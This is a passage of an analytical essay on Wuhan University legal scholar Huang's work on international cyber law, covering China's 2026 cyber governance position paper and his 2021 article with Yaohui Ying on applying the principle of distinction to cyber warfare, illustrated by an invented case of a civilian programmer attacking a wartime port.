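Three months later its International Cooperation Bureau, whose main tasks include helping to write international rules for cyberspace, asked him to explain the Tallinn Manual 2.0. On 30 March 2017 Huang spoke for almost three hours to nearly 30 of the bureau's officials, including its director, Qi Xiaoxia. According to Wuhan University, he drew on his time in the manual's expert group and suggested how China might respond to the book. Qi told him the material had important implications for China's work abroad. This is the clearest case on record of Huang advising Chinese officials directly, though the university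 did not publish his recommendations.

Experts from the Foreign Ministry's treaty and law department, among other bodies, worked on *On Cyber Sovereignty*, but no known source shows Huang working for the ministry itself.

On 3 September 2024 Huang spoke at a seminar in Beijing on building a "community with a shared future in cyberspace", the official Chinese phrase for international cooperation online. He said that the internet thrives on innovation but that its long-term prosperity depends on governance by rules, and he called for the rules to be continually improved. The World Internet Conference, which published his remarks, had become an international organisation based in Beijing in 2022, with Alibaba and Tencent among its founders. Huang stayed close to official language, using the formula "extensive consultation" and "joint contribution", which also appears in both 2021 papers on sovereignty.

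### The university's joint projects with Europe

Wuhan University is the only Chinese institution among the six partners in the Cyber Law Toolkit, a free online resource that applies international law to invented cyber incidents, including the power grid case *Scenario 03*. By the 2025 update, the toolkit had 35 such scenarios, nearly 80 real incidents and the legal positions of 35 states, according to the University of Exeter's *Award-winning cyber law resource has 2025 update*. The other partners include the US Naval War College, the ICRC and the CCDCOE, whose first manual Huang had criticised.

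Huang may well have helped to arrange this, since his co-author Kubo Mačák leads the toolkit's editorial team. But Exeter does not mention Huang in its announcement, and the other two editors come from the Czech cyber security agency and the CCDCOE.

Hui Chen, an assistant researcher at the Institute for Cyberspace Governance, was one of four contributors to *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a joint European and Chinese study published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Another contributor, Yaohui Ying, has written with Huang and now teaches at a different university in Wuhan. Huang is not listed as a contributor, and neither his institute nor his university was among the organisers.

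The study deals with questions he had raised in 2014. The contributors hold that a technical finding or a political accusation cannot by itself establish that a state broke the law; that requires legal attribution under the ordinary rules of state responsibility. Both sides agreed that a state must substantiate its allegations. Huang had wanted a higher standard of proof, and a decade later the specialists still disagreed over how much evidence a state needs, especially before it takes countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make a wrongdoer stop. The study recommends clearer thresholds and urges states not to accuse others in public without enough support.

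### China's position paper of July 2026

The UN's Global Mechanism on information technology and international security held its first plenary meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. It is the UN's first permanent forum for such talks, according to Fudan University's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026). China submitted a new paper there, which the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for cyber and digital affairs presented. The ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance in the Digital Intelligence Age* (2026) announced respect for "digital sovereignty" as a new principle that follows on from cyber sovereignty. The ministry did not credit Huang or any other scholar with the text.

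The 2021 expert group had already described digital sovereignty as a European idea, quoting the European Parliament's definition, which concerns Europe's ability to act independently in the digital world. China's use of the term in 2026 is quite close to that. In *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), the government says every country has the right to choose its own path in artificial intelligence (AI) and its own AI technologies, products and services. It adds, "No country should be forced to take sides", probably referring to American pressure on buyers of Chinese technology.

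The 2021 text already included the right to choose a path of development, but applied it to policies and models of governance, not products. Other demands also carry over, such as open supply chains and no arms race in cyberspace. There are new requests for global standards to test the risks of large AI models, and for rules that keep up with AI and quantum technology. The blunt statement that private companies should not take over governing from states is also new. The 2021 experts spoke more loosely of "multi-party participation".

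The newer paper is much less legally precise. The government did not define digital sovereignty, explain what would violate it or list the duties attached to it. The 2021 group had done all three for cyber sovereignty. The government also left out the clauses on online content and did not mention human rights.

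## Targeting in cyber war and the record on autonomous weapons, 2021 to 2026

At the New York meeting where China presented its 2026 position paper, the ICRC asked states to focus on the limits that humanitarian law sets on cyber operations that do no physical damage (*Global Mechanism on ICTs*, statement of 22 July 2026). The Chinese government has long preferred to avoid this subject.

Huang had written about this body of law five years earlier with Yaohui Ying, then his doctoral student. The ICRC's journal, the *International Review of the Red Cross*, published their article, *The application of the principle of distinction in the cyber context*, online on 24 February 2021. Huang and Ying described it as the first paper by Chinese scholars on the principle of distinction in cyber warfare. On 18 March, evidently of the same year, Huang gave a keynote on the subject at an online seminar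 that the ICRC and the journal organised. According to Wuhan University, he argued for a dynamic and evolutionary reading of the existing rules.

China's delegate had told AALCO's 2019 session that "no cyber wars shall be permitted" and that developing countries would be at a disadvantage in drafting rules for them. Huang and Ying found this caution partly understandable but suggested it might be a delaying tactic while China had no worked-out position. They saw no legal obstacle to applying humanitarian law online, and thought China would probably have to take a stance "whether China likes it or not". Their wording is blunt, given how closely other work Huang led matches government texts. The ICRC's 2026 statement addresses part of China's concern by adding that nothing in humanitarian law legitimises aggression or any other unlawful use of force.

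An invented case illustrates the authors' tests. Norland and Sudland are now at war. Mara, a freelance programmer in Norland, helps its army disable the control system of Sudland's largest port, where cranes load ammunition for the front and unload most of the country's grain. Sudland wants to know whether it may attack Mara, and Norland's lawyers need to know whether the port was a lawful target.

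### Soldiers nobody can see

If Mara were a combatant, Sudland could attack her at any time, but it could not prosecute her for acts of war that complied with humanitarian law, and she would be a prisoner of war if captured. To qualify for this status under the Geneva Conventions, fighters must answer to a responsible commander, wear a fixed sign recognisable at a distance, carry their arms openly, obey the laws of war and belong to a party to the conflict.

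The drafters assumed that opposing forces could usually see each other. Huang and Ying point out that the target of a cyber operation cannot see who is conducting it, so a uniform does not help the enemy identify combatants. Carrying a cyber weapon openly is even harder to imagine, since lawyers have trouble defining one. Some scholars have proposed marking military computers instead, as armies mark their vehicles and ships. Huang and Ying reject this because marking a computer would make every system connected to it a target. According to a footnote in Ying's Chinese translation of the article, automated programs could find marked computers within minutes.

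They therefore treat the sign and the open carrying of arms as matters of form, and give most weight to command, obedience to the law and a link with a warring party. Few online groups would meet these criteria, because members often do not know each other and can ignore an order or leave without consequence. The authors do not settle how much control a state must have over a group before the group belongs to it. They suggest in a footnote that the effective control test is unsuitable here, because it measures control over particular acts rather than over the people. Huang had defended that test in 2014 for the separate question of attribution.

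The article is less clear about what remains of the duty to be recognisable. Huang and Ying write that distinctive signs and openly carried arms probably need not be considered in cyber war, yet conclude that cyber combatants must still distinguish themselves from civilians. They barely explain how. They cite the Tallinn Manual 2.0 for the argument that regular forces can still wear uniforms, and see some merit in the argument, but expect uniforms to bring little practical benefit. They may underrate the benefit, because an enemy can also bomb a cyber unit, and soldiers who work in civilian clothes on one floor of an office block endanger everyone else in the building.

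Mara has no commander and has joined no organised force, so she is a civilian. If Sudland captures her, she cannot claim combatant immunity, and Sudland's courts may try her even for acts a soldier could lawfully have committed. Sudland may attack her only while she is taking a direct part in hostilities.

### When the programmer becomes a target

The authors start from guidance on direct participation in hostilities that the ICRC issued in 2009. It has three conditions, and a civilian who fails to meet any one of them stays protected:

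- **Harm:** the act must be likely to impair a party's military operations, or to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
- **Causation:** there must be a direct causal link between the act, or a coordinated military operation of which it is an integral part, and the harm.
- **Link to the conflict:** the purpose of the act must be to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

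Huang and Ying judge harm by what an act was objectively likely to do. They apply this test to two well-known operations, supposing that civilians had carried them out during a war. The 2007 operations against Estonia would not have met the test, because they caused large-scale inconvenience but no injury or destruction. Stuxnet would have met it, because it damaged Iranian centrifuges.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 also counts acts that were merely intended to have such effects, which Huang and Ying think leaves too much room for discretion. If Mara launched a program that could never have run on the port's machines, she might lose her protection under the manual but would keep it under their stricter test. Their Estonian example could mislead because it leaves out harm to military operations, which is enough under the ICRC's guidance even if nothing is damaged. Mara would therefore meet the condition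 if her program delayed the ammunition for two days without damaging a crane.

Huang and Ying are less strict about causation than the ICRC's guidance, which requires the harm to follow in "one causal step". A cyber operation may be intended solely to cause a knock-on effect several steps away, so they would ask whether the harm was a normal and natural consequence of the act and whether the person could foresee it. Their test makes it easier to treat a civilian as a target, but it still protects a contractor who only runs web pages or manages email log-ins for the army.

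To decide where direct causation begins, the authors borrow the "cyber kill chain", a model by the American arms company Lockheed Martin. It divides an attack into seven steps:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects a target.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker combines malicious code with a way of exploiting a weakness.
3. Delivery: the attacker sends the result to the target, for example by email or on a USB drive.
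4. Exploitation: the code uses the weakness to get in.
5. Installation: the code establishes itself in the system.
6. Command and control: the attacker directs it from outside.
7. Action on objectives: the attacker carries out the intended damage, theft or disruption.

Huang and Ying think a direct causal link is hard to establish before the end of the fourth step, because the person may not foresee what comes next. From installation onwards, the person probably can. Under this reading, Mara's protection would be in doubt if she only scanned the port's network or emailed an infected file to a crane operator. She would probably lose it once she installed the program.

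The authors' examples of programmers don't fit this line well. A civilian who only writes malware that could shut down critical infrastructure remains protected. So does one who sends it to the army for no particular operation, which they compare to transporting weapons. But if the program is meant for a specific hostile act, they treat supplying it as an integral part of the operation. Mara wrote her program for this port, so she could lose her protection for work done at the second step.

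The examples seem a better guide than the model. Someone who tailors a program to a port's cranes may know more about the likely damage than the soldier who runs it. The steps may also become harder to separate. The ICRC's July 2026 working paper, *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict*, reports that some AI tools can already perform complex tasks across the kill chain. If Mara gave such a tool a single instruction, her own conduct would not change between the break-in and the installation.

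The link to the conflict is easier to establish in her case, because she acts for Norland and against Sudland. A gang that locked the port's computers purely for ransom would lack that link. Huang and Ying would also protect people who act under coercion and people who don't know that hackers have hijacked their computers.

Huang and Ying have more trouble deciding how long a civilian who takes part in hostilities loses protection. Under the ICRC's guidance, the civilian regains it each time a hostile act ends. Israel's Supreme Court, in a case on targeted killings, worried that this creates a "revolving door" that lets a fighter repeatedly return to safety. Huang and Ying concede that strictly separating one act from the next makes little operational sense when someone launches many cyber operations in quick succession. They still refuse to count the intervals as participation, because that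 would treat a civilian like a member of an organised armed group, who can be targeted for as long as they have a continuous combat role.

If Mara attacks the port on Monday and again on Thursday, Sudland may not attack her on Tuesday unless she has joined such a group. The rule protects civilians but may be nearly impossible for Sudland to use, because a program can finish in seconds, long before anyone has traced it. The authors say a civilian is a target "at least" while the program is running, and leave open how much preparation counts.

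Cases like Mara's have become more pressing since 2021. The ICRC reports that analysts have counted dozens of civilian hacker groups taking part in wars between states since 2022. Rodenhäuser, D’Cunha and colleagues (2025) warn in *From hackers to tech companies* that civilian involvement may become more direct and widespread as governments mobilise whole societies for defence.

In its 2026 working paper, the ICRC puts more emphasis on restraining hackers than Huang and Ying do in their article. Civilian hackers must obey humanitarian law when they act in connection with an armed conflict, and states must take all appropriate measures to stop those under their jurisdiction from violating it. The ICRC also warns that a child with a smartphone can now take part in cyber operations, and may become a target by doing so. It agrees with Huang and Ying that technology company employees are civilians,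 who lose protection only if their own work amounts to direct participation in hostilities.

### The port and the two-part test

The port's control system, like Sudland's power grid, is a military objective only if it meets both parts of the test, effective contribution and definite advantage. Huang and Ying reject two readings that would weaken this test.

One reading, which they trace to US military manuals, includes objects that indirectly sustain an enemy's ability to fight. Under that reading, the port might be a target if it handled no ammunition but exported the oil that paid for Sudland's war. They reject this reading, arguing that almost everything in cyberspace has some military potential, so counting indirect support would leave the category almost unlimited.

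The other reading assumes that an object's contribution to the enemy will generally make attacking it advantageous. Huang and Ying reply that networks are resilient. An army may depend on a cable, yet cutting it may achieve very little if the data takes another route. They also point out that the treaty's drafters considered several other words, including "direct" and "substantial", before settling on a "definite" advantage. That history shows that the drafters chose the word carefully, but not how certain an attacker has to be.

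The authors use Stuxnet to show how hard it is to measure an advantage. Iran stopped feeding uranium into thousands of centrifuges, but outsiders could not tell whether the worm or ordinary technical faults were responsible. The example is only partly relevant, because an attack's legality depends on the circumstances at the time, not on later doubts about its results.

Norland has a good case if stopping the cranes would keep ammunition from troops who need it that week. Its case is much weaker if Sudland can load the same ammunition at another harbour that evening. Hoping that empty shops will turn voters against Sudland's government does not count, because the advantage has to be military.

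The grain does not by itself make the port immune, since Huang and Ying apply the same test to shared, or "dual-use", systems. Such systems are common. The article cites an estimate that about 98 per cent of US government communications use civilian networks, though not all of these communications are military. China has included civil–military integration in two defence white papers. Huang and Ying do not think the whole internet could qualify as a target, and an attack on all of it would in any case cause disproportionate harm.

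If the port qualifies, Norland still has to consider the people who need the grain. The ICRC says an attacker must assess all reasonably foreseeable direct and indirect effects on civilians, and do everything feasible to avoid or at least minimise the harm. It also wants states to separate military systems from civilian ones where feasible, which would help with a data centre but might be impractical for a port's cranes.

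Norland may also be unsure whether the army uses the port. Under Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the two-part test, an attacker in doubt must presume that a normally civilian object is not serving the military. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 requires only a "careful assessment" before the attacker concludes that it is. Huang and Ying cite both rules as though they had the same effect, but the treaty's presumption protects civilians better.

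### Deleted records and idle cranes

Suppose Mara's program also erases the port's records of food shipments. If data are not legally an "object", the ban on attacking civilian objects may not cover the deletion. Most of the Tallinn Manual 2.0's experts thought data were not an object, though a minority thought certain data should count. A 1987 ICRC commentary had described an object as something visible and tangible.

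The treaty's different language versions do not settle the question. The French word *bien* can cover intangible property, while the Chinese word 物体 normally means something material that takes up space. Another scholar has suggested dividing data by function. Under this approach, the code that makes a machine work could be a military objective, while the contents of a medical database or library catalogue mostly could not.

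In a 2019 collection that Huang edited on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, Zhu Yanxin of the Chinese military's National Defence University argued instead that data can be a military objective without being an object, because the treaty applies its two conditions only "in so far as objects are concerned". Huang and Ying disagree because the law divides targets into people and objects, and if data were neither, there would be no usable test for which data an army may attack.

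They conclude that at least essential civilian data are civilian objects. They argue that the meaning of a treaty's words can change over time, and that a file should not lose protection because an office has moved it from paper to a computer. This goes further than the majority view in the manual and departs from the ordinary meaning of the Chinese text. Critics fear that treating data as objects would create more lawful targets, or would forbid psychological operations that states already conduct. Limiting the claim to essential data partly answers the second objection, but the authors do not define "essential" themselves. Wartime records of food shipments would have a strong claim to protection, unlike the port's old marketing emails.

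Suppose instead that the program leaves the cranes idle for a week without deleting or breaking anything. Huang and Ying adopt the Tallinn Manual 2.0's definition of an attack, under which this may not count as one. In a footnote they worry about excluding severe disruption without physical harm, but they do not replace the definition. Their position on data helps when a program destroys important files, but it does much less for people who go hungry because an undamaged port has stopped operating.

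The ICRC puts more emphasis on this gap. In its 2026 working paper, it counts the disabling of services without physical damage among the most important cyber threats to civilians in war. But an ICRC page on humanitarian law and policy still lists as open questions whether civilian data have the same protection as civilian objects and whether disruption alone can be an attack. Huang and Ying are firmer than that page on essential data, but more hesitant about disruption than the ICRC's recent appeals.

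States have at least moved closer to agreement on the general principle since the article appeared. In October 2024, an international Red Cross conference that brought together all states adopted a resolution affirming that humanitarian law protects civilians against the risks of cyber activities in armed conflict, according to the ICRC. In 2021, Huang and Ying thought it was probably too early to press for a treaty on cyber warfare. They preferred to develop the existing rules through interpretation and state practice, but if that proved insufficient, they wanted new rules before a "cyber Pearl Harbor".

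### Military AI and autonomous weapons

No known article or speech by Huang, in Chinese or English, sets out his views on AI in war or on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Chinese journal databases may contain work that is not on the open web. His 2021 article with Ying mentions AI only when describing another scholar's account of US military systems, and the old staff profile on Wuhan University's *Public International Law* page lists neither subject among his interests.
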